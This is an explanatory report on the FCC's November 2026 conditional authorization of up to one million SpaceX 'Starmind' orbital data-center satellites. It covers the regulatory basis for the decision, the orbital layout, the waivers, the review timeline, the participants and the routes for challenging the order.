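# The FCC's November 2026 authorization of SpaceX's Starmind satellites: terms and regulatory path

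## What does the FCC decide when it licenses a satellite system?

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications in the US, authorized the rocket and satellite company SpaceX to deploy and operate up to one million satellites that would serve as data centers in orbit. SpaceX calls the constellation Starmind. The FCC granted part of the application, with conditions, and left another part undecided. The decision, DA 26-1273 (the Starmind order), is the first US authorization for a constellation of data centers in space, according to the FCC release reproduced in David's *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (2026).

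An orbital data center is a satellite that carries computer chips and processes data in orbit. FCC chairman Brendan Carr also calls them "orbital compute modules" in a post quoted in Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). The attraction is mostly power. Tokos (2026) explains in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* that data centers on the ground can cover several football fields and need immense amounts of electricity and water. They also face strained power grids and opposition from neighbours. In orbit, clouds don't block sunlight from solar panels, and in some orbits the panels are in sunlight almost constantly.

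Cooling is a weaker argument for putting data centers in space than it seems. Although space is cold, it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate its heat through large panels. Tokos cites a calculation that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. That figure is for one large facility. Starmind would spread its computing over many satellites, each with its own radiators, but this would not reduce the total heat. SpaceX has warned investors that its plans for computing in orbit are unproven and may never become commercially viable, according to Via Satellite (2026), which cited Reuters.

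### Why a telecommunications regulator decides

The FCC's power over satellites comes from the Communications Act of 1934 and concerns their radios. Nobody may transmit from a US-licensed satellite, or from a ground station that communicates with one, without FCC authority. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the July order that rewrote the agency's satellite rules, restates this principle. The FCC licenses the "space station", its term for the radio equipment aboard, and uses "satellite" and "spacecraft" for the physical object.

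This distinction matters more than usual for Starmind because the satellites would exchange most of their data over optical inter-satellite links, which use lasers and need no radio spectrum. They would use radio to supplement the lasers and for backup and emergency telemetry, tracking and command (TT&C), the signals with which an operator monitors and controls a satellite. The FCC's authority over a million computers in orbit therefore comes from their use of radio equipment that is largely for backup. In a passage of the Starmind order that David quotes, the FCC says that technologies such as manufacturing and artificial intelligence are moving into space and need spectrum for backup and emergency operations.

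The FCC must decide whether granting a license would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", which the Communications Act gives no formula for measuring. Other provisions direct the FCC to encourage new technologies and the "larger and more effective use of radio". This gives the agency wide discretion. In the Starmind order, it looked well beyond radio interference and found that approval would let SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology that advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence". Because the test is so broad, opponents of an application can also raise matters that have little to do with radio, such as collisions or the brightness of the night sky.

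Several other bodies hold powers that an FCC licence does not replace:

- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches, under a set of rules called Part 450. SpaceX needs FAA authority for the rockets that carry Starmind, whatever the FCC has said about the satellites. Those rules are changing too: the Department of Transportation proposed five amendments in October, according to SatNews' *DOT Proposes Five FAA Rule Changes to Streamline Part 450 Commercial Launch* (2026).
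- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, registers the frequencies and orbits of satellite systems so that different countries' systems can coexist. Governments make these filings, and for American companies the FCC submits them. Registration affects a system's standing towards foreign systems. It does not give a company permission to operate under US law.
- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration speaks for federal agencies that use radio, and works with the FCC to protect their satellite systems.

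The FCC has no authority over satellites that the Defense Department owns, but a company that sells satellite services to the military does need an FCC licence (Breaking Defense, 2026).

### From application to decision

An applicant files through the FCC's online system. The application describes the satellites' orbits and frequencies, the company's ownership and its plan for limiting debris. It also explains why approval would serve the public and lists any rules the company wants waived. The FCC's Space Bureau licenses satellites under authority delegated by the commissioners. Its staff check whether the application is fit for review and, if it is, publish a notice accepting it. Acceptance starts the review and does not indicate any view on the merits.

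The FCC's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), also allowed 30 days for comments and petitions to deny, ten more for SpaceX to respond and a further seven for replies. A comment may support the application, criticize it or propose conditions, while a petition to deny formally asks the FCC to reject it. SpaceX answered both in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

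Companies and other interested parties can keep arguing their case to FCC officials after the comment periods end. The Bureau put the Starmind application under "permit-but-disclose" procedures, which allow these presentations as long as a copy or summary of each is placed on the public record. The record on which the agency decides can therefore be quite different from the one that existed when the comment period closed.

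Either the Space Bureau or the commissioners then decide, and the document number normally shows which. "DA" stands for delegated authority and marks a staff decision, while a number that begins with "FCC" marks a decision of the commissioners. Staff issued the Starmind order under a DA number, and the commissioners adopted the July rewrite of the satellite rules as FCC 26-47.

For many large applications, the FCC chooses something between full approval and denial, using conditions, waivers and deferrals. Conditions attach limits or duties to a grant. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* summarizes those on Starmind as spectrum restrictions, interference safeguards and deployment deadlines. A waiver sets aside a rule in one case but leaves it in place for everyone else. A deferral leaves part of an application undecided. In January 2026,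 for example, the FCC authorized 7,500 more second-generation satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, bringing the total to 15,000. It deferred action on the remaining satellites and on several frequency bands that SpaceX had requested.

### The ordinary rules for constellations

Starmind is a non-geostationary (NGSO) satellite system. Its satellites move across the sky as seen from the ground, so satellites from two such systems on the same frequencies will repeatedly line up and interfere with each other. The FCC usually handles this with a processing round, in which it considers competing applications for the same spectrum together. Systems approved in a round have a recognized status when they share spectrum with one another and with later systems.

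Because that status is valuable, a company might apply for it with a constellation it may never build. Two further rules guard against this. The first sets milestones, which are deadlines for having a stated number of satellites in orbit and operating. Under the older rules, the deadlines are six years for half the system and nine years for all of it. An operator that misses the first deadline loses the right to add satellites beyond those it has already deployed. The second rule requires a surety bond, a financial guarantee that pays the government if the licensee fails to deploy as required.

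SpaceX asked the FCC to waive all three requirements for Starmind. It also asked to use its radio bands on an unprotected, non-interference basis, meaning that it may transmit only without harming other users' signals and has no claim to protection from theirs. A system with no claim to protection does not keep rivals from using the spectrum, so there is less reason to make it queue or to penalize it for building slowly. The argument is less persuasive for space in orbit, which a constellation of this size would also take up.

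An applicant must also submit a debris plan explaining how it will limit the risk of collisions and dispose of its satellites at the end of their missions. Satellites below 2,000 km must ordinarily re-enter the atmosphere within five years of ending their missions. The debris requirement has led the FCC, a radio regulator, to supervise much of what happens to the spacecraft itself.

### The 2026 overhaul, and which rules governed Starmind

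For years these requirements were in Part 25 of the FCC's rules, which the *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) calls a "patchwork". On 22 July 2026, while the Starmind application was pending, all three commissioners voted to replace Part 25 with a new Part 100, according to the FCC (2026). In a statement published with the order, Carr wrote that companies needed a framework that would let them operate "hundreds of thousands of satellites" and that should accommodate data centers, among other things.

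The main change is in where a review begins. Under Part 100 the FCC presumes that an application serves the public interest if it complies with the rules, an approach the agency calls "default to yes". Applicants certify compliance on standard forms instead of writing long technical narratives, and staff concentrate on seven categories that call for a closer look:

- failure to make a required certification;
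- waiver requests;
- access to the US market for foreign-licensed systems;
- foreign ownership;
- processing rounds;
- constraints on spectrum;
- coordination with federal agencies.

Whether a proposed business is likely to work is not among them.

The timetable is tighter as well. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, lists a 30-day check for completeness, a 15-day public notice period and ten days for oppositions. If the FCC has not acted within 60 days after public comment ends, it must give the applicant specific reasons. It may also grant some applications on the condition that coordination with other spectrum users, or review of a debris plan, happens later.

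For constellations, Part 100 makes processing rounds voluntary. The FCC will open one every year in each of the main satellite bands. An operator that joins must post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as its satellites go up and reaches zero at 90% deployment. It must still meet the six- and nine-year milestones, but if it misses the first, it now loses its place in the queue instead of having its constellation capped. An operator that stays out posts no bond and follows looser milestones modelled on the ITU's. Under the FCC's 2025 proposal, the first of these required only one satellite within seven years (DLA Piper, 2025). The operator must also keep its system compatible with existing and future ones.

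Operators face some stricter duties, such as sharing data on where their satellites are and where they are heading. The FCC also gains the power to end a licence automatically in certain cases, though the operator must still control its satellites until they have left orbit.

Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expects difficult applications to remain difficult under the new system, which seems right for a constellation of a million satellites. But Part 100 would have removed the need for two of SpaceX's waivers, because an operator can decline to join a processing round and then owes no bond.

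The FCC has adopted Part 100, but it is unconfirmed whether it was in force on 25 November. The new licensing rules take effect on a date that the Space Bureau announces in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, after the Office of Management and Budget finishes reviewing the paperwork the rules impose on the public. Until then, the FCC decides applications under Part 25. After that date, the Bureau will try to apply the new review process to pending applications too, but without the new time limits.

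Part 25 probably governed the decision. The FCC released its overhaul four months before the Starmind order. An earlier set of its satellite rules, published in April 2024, did not take effect until that December, after the same kind of review, according to an FCC notice (2024). SpaceX had also framed its waiver requests around Part 25. The reported deployment deadline is less helpful. Inquisitr puts it at 2040 for the full constellation, far beyond the nine years in the old rules, but either a waiver of Part 25 or the looser milestones of Part 100 could explain that date.

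Which rules apply matters more for the waivers, the bond and the milestones than for day-to-day operation, because the FCC carried most of its technical and operating requirements over into Part 100. Once the new rules take effect, they will also apply to existing licences, including Starmind's, subject to the terms already in each licence.

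## What did the FCC authorize SpaceX to put in orbit?

The Starmind order allows SpaceX to operate up to one million satellites in six orbital shells, or bands of altitude, between 500 km and 1,002 km above the Earth. SpaceX got the full number of satellites it requested, but only a third of the altitude range. Before it deploys anything in the four shells above 600 km, it must apply to modify its licence and submit a final plan for disposing of old satellites, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

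### The satellites

SpaceX calls its first design AI1. With its solar panels open, AI1 is 70 m across and 20 m tall, wider than a Boeing 747-8 airliner, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). SpaceX released these figures in June, shortly before its initial public offering.

*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the size of the satellites as 70–75 m. The 70 m figure matches AI1's wingspan, so it most likely comes from SpaceX's published design and measures the distance between the tips of the solar panels. The origin of the 75 m figure is unclear.

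Boucher's *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (2026) includes SpaceX's picture of AI1, which shows large solar arrays and a central radiator. Both must grow with the computing power aboard, because more chips use more electricity and give off more heat. Later satellites may therefore look quite different. The FCC noted in February that SpaceX had said it would build different versions of the hardware for different shells, so multiplying AI1's dimensions by a million would give a poor estimate of the finished constellation.

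### The six shells

Two of the shells lie entirely between 500 and 600 km, and the other four start at 686 km or higher. SpaceX's March filing described four shells whose lowest and highest altitudes, 686 and 1,002 km, match those of the upper four in the order. The figures below come from that filing, but they could still change because SpaceX called the layout "representative".

| Altitude | Inclination | Layers | Planes per layer | Satellites per plane | Total satellites |
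|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | 29.32–30.5° | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | 97.13–98.22° | 22 | 1 | 11,131 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | 29.36–30.5° | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | 99.36–99.45° | 22 | 1 | 11,539 | 253,858 |

Inclination is the angle between an orbit and the equator. A satellite at 30 degrees stays roughly between the latitudes of Cairo and Durban, while one at 98 degrees passes close to both poles. An orbital plane is the flat surface on which an orbit lies, and many satellites can follow one another around the same plane.

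SpaceX divides each shell into 22 or 25 thin layers, which would be between one and two kilometres apart if evenly spaced. Satellites in the same plane would be about 135 km apart in the 30-degree shells but only 4 km apart in the near-polar shells, where each layer has a single plane of more than 11,000 satellites. At orbital speed, a satellite covers 4 km in about half a second. At both levels, the top 11 km of the 30-degree shell overlaps the bottom 11 km of the near-polar shell.

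The layout accounts for 998,240 of the million satellites. If SpaceX keeps to it, only 1,760 are left for the two shells below 600 km, where the FCC has already accepted SpaceX's debris plan. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, also finds that the layout places nearly all the satellites above 600 km. SpaceX applied only for 30-degree and sun-synchronous orbits, so the lower shells presumably use one or both. According to Boucher, the first satellites would fly just below Canadian satellites.

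### Why SpaceX chose these orbits

The near-polar shells use sun-synchronous orbits to get sunlight. These orbits keep nearly the same angle to the Sun all year. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of this extra mass gradually turns the plane of a satellite's orbit. At an altitude of about 700 km and an inclination of about 98 degrees, the plane turns by just under one degree a day, the same rate at which the Earth moves around the Sun.

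Orbital planes turn more slowly at higher altitudes, so a higher orbit needs a slightly greater inclination to stay sun-synchronous. This is why SpaceX gives about 99.4 degrees for its highest shell. The 97.13 degrees it gives for the lower near-polar shell is probably a mistake, since a sun-synchronous orbit at those altitudes needs between 98.2 and 98.4 degrees.

A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit can still pass through the Earth's shadow. To avoid most of the shadow, it must follow the line between day and night, in a dawn-dusk orbit. Boucher shows AI1 in this kind of orbit. Each altitude has essentially one dawn-dusk plane, which would explain why SpaceX puts so many satellites into a single plane per layer. At Starmind's altitudes, even satellites in that plane would pass briefly through shadow during part of the year.

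The other half of the constellation, in the 30-degree shells, would get less sunlight. Each of these satellites would enter the Earth's shadow on every orbit and spend roughly a fifth to a third of its time there. It would need large batteries to keep computing at full power, or it would have to slow down. In its March filing, SpaceX presented near-constant solar power as an advantage of the whole system, which is hard to reconcile with putting half of the satellites in these orbits.

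Launch costs may explain the choice. SpaceX's launch sites in Texas and Florida are at about 26 and 28.5 degrees north, so a rocket can reach a 30-degree orbit by flying almost due east, with the Earth's rotation adding to its speed. The same rocket can carry less to a near-polar orbit. Using both kinds of orbit also avoids crowding all the satellites into dawn-dusk planes.

SpaceX gave other reasons for the overall arrangement:

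- Shells no more than 50 km deep leave the altitudes between them for other operators. SpaceX also claims that they reduce local density, but fitting the same number of satellites into narrower shells makes those shells denser.
- Limiting the number of planes leaves gaps through which rockets can pass on their way to higher orbits.
- "RAAN-locking" means choosing inclinations so that different layers keep a stable position relative to one another. The rate at which a plane turns depends on both altitude and inclination, so this probably accounts for the small ranges of inclination within the 30-degree shells.

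SpaceX also plans to release satellites at low altitude first, to reduce the risk that a design fault will show up only after many of them have climbed higher.

### What SpaceX requested and what it received

| | SpaceX's request | Starmind order |
|---|---|---|
| Number of satellites | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 million |
| Altitudes | 500–2,000 km | 500–1,002 km |
| Orbital shells | Shells up to 50 km deep | Six shells |
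| Use of shells below 600 km | Yes | Yes, in two shells |
| Use of shells above 600 km | Yes | Yes, in four shells, after SpaceX files a licence modification with a final debris plan |
| Disposal in high orbits or around the Sun | Yes | Deferred |

SpaceX itself seems to have proposed the lower altitude limit. Its January application asked for altitudes up to 2,000 km. The representative layout in its 16 March filing stopped at 1,002 km, although that filing still mentioned the wider range. In November the FCC approved 1,002 km as the upper limit. If the FCC had set its own limit to keep Starmind out of high orbits, it would be unlikely to have chosen the same number.

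The change may date from January. In March, SpaceX wrote that its application had also included a table of representative shells, so it may never have had firm plans for the altitudes above 1,002 km. It is unconfirmed whether the company formally amended its request or the FCC authorized the shells that SpaceX had described. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports both ranges without explaining the difference. The FCC does not appear to have deferred the higher altitudes, because the deferred request that GeekRadar describes is about where old satellites may go.

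SpaceX loses little from this in the near term, because it has already planned almost a million satellites below the new ceiling. But if it later wants to use higher orbits, it will have to return to the FCC, and its competitors will be able to object again.

### One million is a ceiling

The order lets SpaceX operate up to a million satellites, but that does not mean the company has built them or will. In March, SpaceX told the FCC that it would deploy in phases and that initial operations would involve "a significantly smaller number of satellites" than the maximum. The licence sets a 2040 deadline for the full constellation, but the first milestone requires only one working satellite.

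SpaceX has just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in space, and it may now deploy up to about 90 times that many for Starmind. Starlink makes up more than half of all working satellites, so a complete Starmind would have at least 45 times as many satellites as now operate in orbit.

Starlink also shows that a company can request far more satellites than it launches. SpaceX sought about 42,000 Starlink satellites, roughly 12,000 in its early applications and 30,000 for the second generation. More than seven years after the first large launch, it has about a quarter of that total in space.

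The FCC approved second-generation Starlink in stages. It approved the full number of Starmind satellites at once, but withheld approval for most of the altitudes until it has seen a final debris plan. The Starmind approval is much more generous on paper, but the FCC still has a say over nearly the entire constellation as SpaceX has planned it.

A company may have several reasons to request more satellites than it expects to launch. SpaceX has not settled Starmind's design, and the higher limit lets it choose later between many small satellites and fewer large ones. Raising the limit afterwards would require another application and probably another round of objections. An applicant may also ask for more than it needs because it expects the regulator to trim its request.

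Canales reports that SpaceX does not have to post the surety bond that normally discourages inflated requests. A very large request can also help a company present its ambitions to investors. In its application, SpaceX described Starmind as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the energy of its star.

Amazon's satellite internet business, Amazon Leo, argued in its petition that the application was both speculative and anticompetitive. Those claims are compatible, although SpaceX called them contradictory. A company planning its own satellites has to allow for a million that might be launched, even if most never are. SpaceX argued more convincingly that it sought no exclusive right to any orbital shell and no priority over future systems.

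The best reason to doubt that SpaceX will come near the ceiling is launch capacity. Starmind depends on Starship, the company's largest rocket, which has reached orbit only twice. Canales calculates that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. At that rate, SpaceX could make about 2,000 launches by the 2040 deadline. Each would have to carry almost 500 satellites to complete the constellation, even if no satellites needed replacing and Starship carried nothing else.

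Regulators can approve more launches, and SpaceX plans many more. It wrote in its share prospectus that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches annually. Canales thinks a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet are more realistic. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company whose petition against Starmind the FCC denied, but his launch calculations don't depend on Viasat's arguments.

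### Is Starmind the first of its kind?

The FCC says it has issued the first US authorization for a constellation of data centers in space. This claim is accurate with all of its qualifications but soon becomes wrong without them.

The American startup Starcloud put an AI chip in orbit before Starmind. In November 2025, it launched a single satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip built for data centers on the ground. China had already started a computing constellation, launching its first 12 satellites in May 2025.

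Inquisitr makes the broader claim that this is the first US authorization for a network designed to process data in orbit. Whether that is true depends on what counts as processing. Satellites have long handled some data on board, and those of the American phone company Iridium have routed calls among themselves since the 1990s. But Iridium uses computing to help deliver a communications service, whereas computing is the service Starmind provides, with communications supporting it.

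The constellation is therefore new in its purpose and size. The FCC has shown that a company can get a satellite licence for a large computing business in space under rules written mainly for communications. It has not endorsed the business, and according to Canales, it said judging the commercial viability of orbital data centers was not its role.

### The rival applications

Two other American companies have applications pending before the FCC. Starcloud wants to operate 88,000 orbital data centers, and Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, has asked for about 51,000. Either constellation would be several times the size of today's Starlink, but the two together would equal only about 14% of Starmind's maximum.

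The FCC said that it was still reviewing other orbital data center proposals and intended to decide them under its regular procedures, EconoTimes reports. It did not commit to approving them or to a particular date. The Starmind order should help the applicants, who can now point to a case where the FCC accepted data centers as a reason to license satellites. They can also expect the FCC to ask hard questions about how they will dispose of satellites in high orbits.

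Blue Origin has already tried to protect its position by asking the FCC, in comments on Starmind, to state in SpaceX's licence that the licence gives no rights to specific orbital shells. SpaceX replied that this was true of every licence and that singling out its own would be unfair. It also argued that low orbits have room for several competing systems as large as Starmind.

Orbits are less interchangeable for data centers than that argument implies. Any operator that wants almost constant sunlight will favor dawn-dusk orbits, where SpaceX already plans to put about half a million satellites. If the FCC considers each application separately, it may approve several constellations without assessing how they would share those orbits.

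## How did the application reach approval, and who can still contest it?

SpaceX filed its application on 30 January 2026, and the Space Bureau granted most of it on 25 November, 299 days later. The FCC has usually taken longer to decide on far smaller constellations. Opponents have until 28 December to begin contesting the grant. Because FCC staff made the decision, the law requires opponents to take their case to the commissioners before going to court.

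### From filing to grant

SpaceX submitted the application on 30 January. The file number contains an earlier date, 8 January, probably because SpaceX opened the file in the FCC's system that day. The Bureau accepted the application for filing on 4 February and set a comment timetable that ended on 23 March.

That was a quick start for an application that left some of the usual detail open. According to the FCC, besides the waivers on processing rounds, milestones and the surety bond, SpaceX requested a waiver, "to the extent necessary", of parts of the standard form on which applicants describe their radio channels, beams and orbital planes. Commenters therefore had 30 days to respond to a constellation whose orbits SpaceX had outlined but not fixed.

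Petitions and comments were due on 6 March. SpaceX answered them all in one filing on 16 March, and its critics had a week to reply. In its reply, the Center for Space Environmentalism, an advocacy group, objected that SpaceX had called environmental concerns "baseless fearmongering".

The formal comment period lasted less than seven weeks, and the Bureau took another eight months to decide. It is unconfirmed what staff asked SpaceX in those months or what the company supplied in response.

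On 8 July, the environmental law organization Earthjustice announced a petition on behalf of a coalition that included DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution. The coalition asked the FCC to stop considering orbital data centers until it had completed a "programmatic" environmental review, according to Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026). Such a review examines the combined effects of a group of related projects, in this case the applications from SpaceX and its rivals.

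Two weeks later, the commissioners instead voted 3–0 for the faster licensing process in Part 100, despite pushback from the House Science Committee, according to the July edition of Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). The FCC continued processing the SpaceX application and granted it in November without the environmental review that the coalition wanted.

SpaceX named the constellation Starmind during the review. The Bureau's February notice and SpaceX's March filing both call it the "SpaceX Orbital Data Center System", so a search for "Starmind" will miss the early documents. The file number, SAT-LOA-20260108-00016, links them to the later ones. When and why SpaceX chose the new name is unconfirmed, but *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) quotes a report in *The Independent* that Musk has described the project as a "sentient sun".

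The Bureau issued the order, with its narrower range of altitudes, on the day before Thanksgiving.

### Who took part

Two satellite companies, Viasat and Kuiper Systems (the Amazon subsidiary behind Amazon Leo), filed petitions to deny the application. Both compete with Starlink. Blue Origin asked for a condition on the licence instead of a denial.

Most of the other known participants were concerned with astronomy, the environment or safety in orbit. They included the American Astronomical Society (AAS), the main professional body for astronomers in the US, and the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space. The foundation commented on several companies' plans for orbital data centers and called for a "robust technical review" (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Members of the public also wrote in, though the total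 number of comments is unconfirmed.

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government workers on environmental matters, filed joint comments with Dinah Bear and John Fitzgerald, according to its announcement, *FCC Must Consider Impacts of Million-Satellite Constellation* (2026). Bear was the top lawyer for many years at the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees how agencies carry out the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

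SpaceX told the FCC that these commenters wanted the application rejected. They denied this in PEER's *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026), explaining that they had asked only whether the FCC could exempt the project from NEPA and other environmental laws. The distinction matters because people who file a petition to deny are formal parties to the case, while those who only comment may have to do more to show that they are entitled to challenge the result.

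Earthjustice's coalition filed its petition four months after the deadline for comments. Earthjustice asked the FCC to add the petition to the record of every orbital data center application. This was a sensible precaution because a court normally reviews an agency's decision on the record the agency had before it, and will not consider an argument the agency had no chance to answer.

### Why staff made the decision

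A decision by Bureau staff has the same legal force as one by the commissioners, but it is less accountable because the public doesn't learn whether any commissioner had doubts. When the commissioners decide a case themselves, each one votes and can publish a statement or dissent.

The FCC's commissioners used to decide the largest satellite cases themselves. They approved the first Starlink constellation in 2018, Amazon's in 2020 and the first part of second-generation Starlink in 2022. In 2026, staff have made similarly important decisions. The chief of the Space Bureau issued the January grant for second-generation Starlink (*Authorization and Order*, 2026). In May, the chiefs of two bureaus ruled on SpaceX's acquisition of spectrum licences from the satellite company EchoStar (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026).

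Leaving the Starmind decision to staff is harder to justify. FCC rules require bureaus to refer an application to the commissioners if it raises new questions of fact, law or policy that existing precedents can't resolve. Carr has called the approval a "historic first". In August, the law firm Morgan Lewis described the environmental question that orbital data centers raise as "novel". A challenger could reasonably use both descriptions to argue that the Bureau exceeded its authority.

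The Bureau can fairly answer that a new kind of business doesn't necessarily raise a new legal question, and that SpaceX asked for a fairly ordinary use of radio. The commissioners had also voted in July for rules that Carr said should accommodate data centers. Even if the objection succeeded, the commissioners could review the case and approve the licence themselves. No participant is known to have objected to a staff decision while the application was pending.

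### Carr's support

Carr did not sign the order, but he had made his sympathies clear. When the Bureau accepted the application in February, he shared the notice on X, which was unusual for such a routine step. In March, while Amazon's petition was pending, he publicly criticized the company for being slow to launch its own satellites.

On the day of the grant he was enthusiastic. "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence," he said in a statement quoted in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). His post on X also praised "competitor constellations", which suggests that he favors orbital data centers in general, not only SpaceX's. It is more troubling that he rebuked Amazon for using a procedure that the FCC provides.

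Bruce Gagnon, who coordinates a campaign against weapons and nuclear power in space, told Grossman that the FCC was "obviously a captured federal agency", meaning one that serves the industry it regulates. He cited the approval itself as the evidence, but the approval alone does not prove that the agency is captured.

A claim of bias would be hard to prove in court. Judges ask whether an official had already made up his mind about the facts and law of the particular case, and support for a policy does not show that. Carr's remarks are also a weak basis for attacking a decision that Bureau staff made, although the chairman has a large say in who runs the bureaus. The remarks could matter more if opponents ask the commissioners to review the decision, since Carr would then vote. Opponents could ask him to step aside, but such requests seldom succeed.

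### Was the review unusually fast?

The FCC approved Starmind faster than any other constellation below. The Starlink filing dates come from file numbers, so SpaceX may have submitted those applications somewhat later.

| Constellation | Satellites approved | Filed | Granted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 | 30 January 2026 | 25 November 2026 | 299 days |
| SpaceX direct-to-phone system | 15,000 | September 2025 | October 2026 | Just over a year |
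| Amazon, first constellation | 3,236 | 4 July 2019 | 30 July 2020 | 392 days |
| Starlink second generation, January 2026 grant | 7,500 more | 11 October 2024 | 9 January 2026 | 455 days |
| Logos | About 4,000 | 30 October 2024 | 30 January 2026 | 457 days |
| Starlink second generation, 2022 grant | 7,500 | 26 May 2020 | 1 December 2022 | 919 days |

SatNews reported the approval of the direct-to-phone system, which would connect to ordinary mobile phones, on 7 October. Logos, a smaller American company, also received partial approval, which the Bureau listed in the FCC's *Actions Taken* (2026).

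The Bureau therefore took three months less to rule on a million satellites than the commissioners had taken to rule on Amazon's 3,236. Much of the work in an ordinary constellation case goes into deciding how systems will share spectrum and which has priority. SpaceX asked for no priority or protection from interference and planned to send most of Starmind's data by laser, which left fewer radio questions to settle regardless of the number of satellites. That number matters much more for collisions and disposal.

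The Bureau saved time by postponing the most difficult part of the disposal question, the final plan for the four upper shells. Partial grants make the FCC look faster in other cases too. The commissioners took two and a half years to approve the first 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, but after more than five and a half years the FCC still had not decided on about half of the 30,000 SpaceX requested.

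The Starmind review looks slower when compared with targets for future applications. Part 100 would have required a decision or an explanation within 60 days, by 22 May, and the Bureau took six months longer. A bill before Congress would require decisions on satellite applications within a year, which the Bureau would have met with 66 days to spare. According to Akin's February edition, lawmakers revised the bill after concerns that an earlier version could lead to automatic approval of large constellations if the FCC missed its deadline. The revised version would require the FCC to consider a constellation's size, among other factors, when deciding which applications can qualify for automatic approval.

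The FCC accepted the full million satellites before it had settled how SpaceX would dispose of most of them. That is a better criticism of the approval than its speed. The pace was quick, but 299 days is not so short that it suggests the Bureau skipped a review.

### How opponents can challenge the order

Most of the deadlines fall 30 days after the order's release. That day is Christmas Day, a holiday, so the FCC moves them to the next working day, Monday, 28 December.

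| Route | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Petition for reconsideration | Space Bureau | 28 December 2026 |
| Application for review | Commissioners | 28 December 2026, or 30 days after the Bureau rules on reconsideration |
| Review on the commissioners' own initiative | Commissioners | 4 January 2027 |
| Appeal | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | 30 days after the commissioners' decision |

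A petition for reconsideration asks the Bureau to change its own decision. It suits opponents with new evidence, such as events since their last chance to comment. Repeating an earlier argument rarely helps, because the same staff have already rejected it.

An application for review goes to the commissioners instead of the Bureau. The challenger must identify a serious fault, such as a conflict with the law, an important factual error, an unfair procedure or a policy question that the commissioners have never settled. The challenger can't raise anything that the Bureau had no opportunity to consider, so anyone with a new argument has to seek reconsideration first. The commissioners can uphold the order, change it, set it aside or send it back to the Bureau. They can also reject an application without giving reasons.

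Both routes are open to parties and to anyone else the decision harms. Someone who was not a party must explain that harm and give a good reason for not taking part earlier. Viasat and Amazon should have no trouble with this. PEER at least commented on time. Any group that first appeared with the July petition is in a weaker position, although it can argue that it objected four months before the Bureau decided.

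PEER used this kind of procedure in August, when it asked the FCC to review and reverse its approval of Reflect Orbital's Earendil-1 satellite, according to the page for PEER's *Groups Demand FAA Reject Rule Waiving Environmental Requirements for Commercial Rocket Launches*. Reflect Orbital wants to use mirrors in orbit to send sunlight to the ground after dark.

### Getting to court

Under the Communications Act, anyone who wants to challenge a staff decision in court must first file an application for review by the commissioners. A petition for reconsideration does not meet this requirement. The 30-day period for an appeal begins only when the commissioners have dealt with the application. Appeals over FCC licences go only to the D.C. Circuit.

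DarkSky, then called the International Dark-Sky Association, could appeal the 2022 Starlink grant directly to the court because the commissioners had issued it. The court ruled against the group in July 2024, about 19 months after the grant. A Starmind case would probably take longer because the challenger must first ask the commissioners to review the Bureau's decision, and the law sets no deadline for their answer. If they didn't answer, the challenger could ask the court to order a decision, but judges usually give agencies a lot of time before stepping in.

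SpaceX can use its licence while challenges are pending, unless the FCC or the court issues a stay. To get a stay, opponents would have to show, among other things, that they are likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without one. Irreparable harm would be difficult to show because SpaceX expects to begin with a small part of the constellation. The company takes a risk if it invests heavily before the challenges are over, since a court could still send the licence back to the FCC.

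The judges would decide whether the FCC followed the law and explained its decision reasonably, not whether a million satellites are a good idea. They tend to defer to agencies on technical matters such as interference, but since 2024 they have had to interpret statutes for themselves. This could matter because, as Smith reports, the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Opponents would have a better chance of overturning that ruling than the Bureau's engineering judgments.

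### Who might bring a challenge

On 7 December, opponents in the US and abroad were still looking for ways to overturn the grant, according to Pultarova (2026, *Pollution and collision risks*). Whether any of them has filed is unconfirmed. A lack of filings by that date would mean little, because they had three weeks left and lawyers often use all the time they have.

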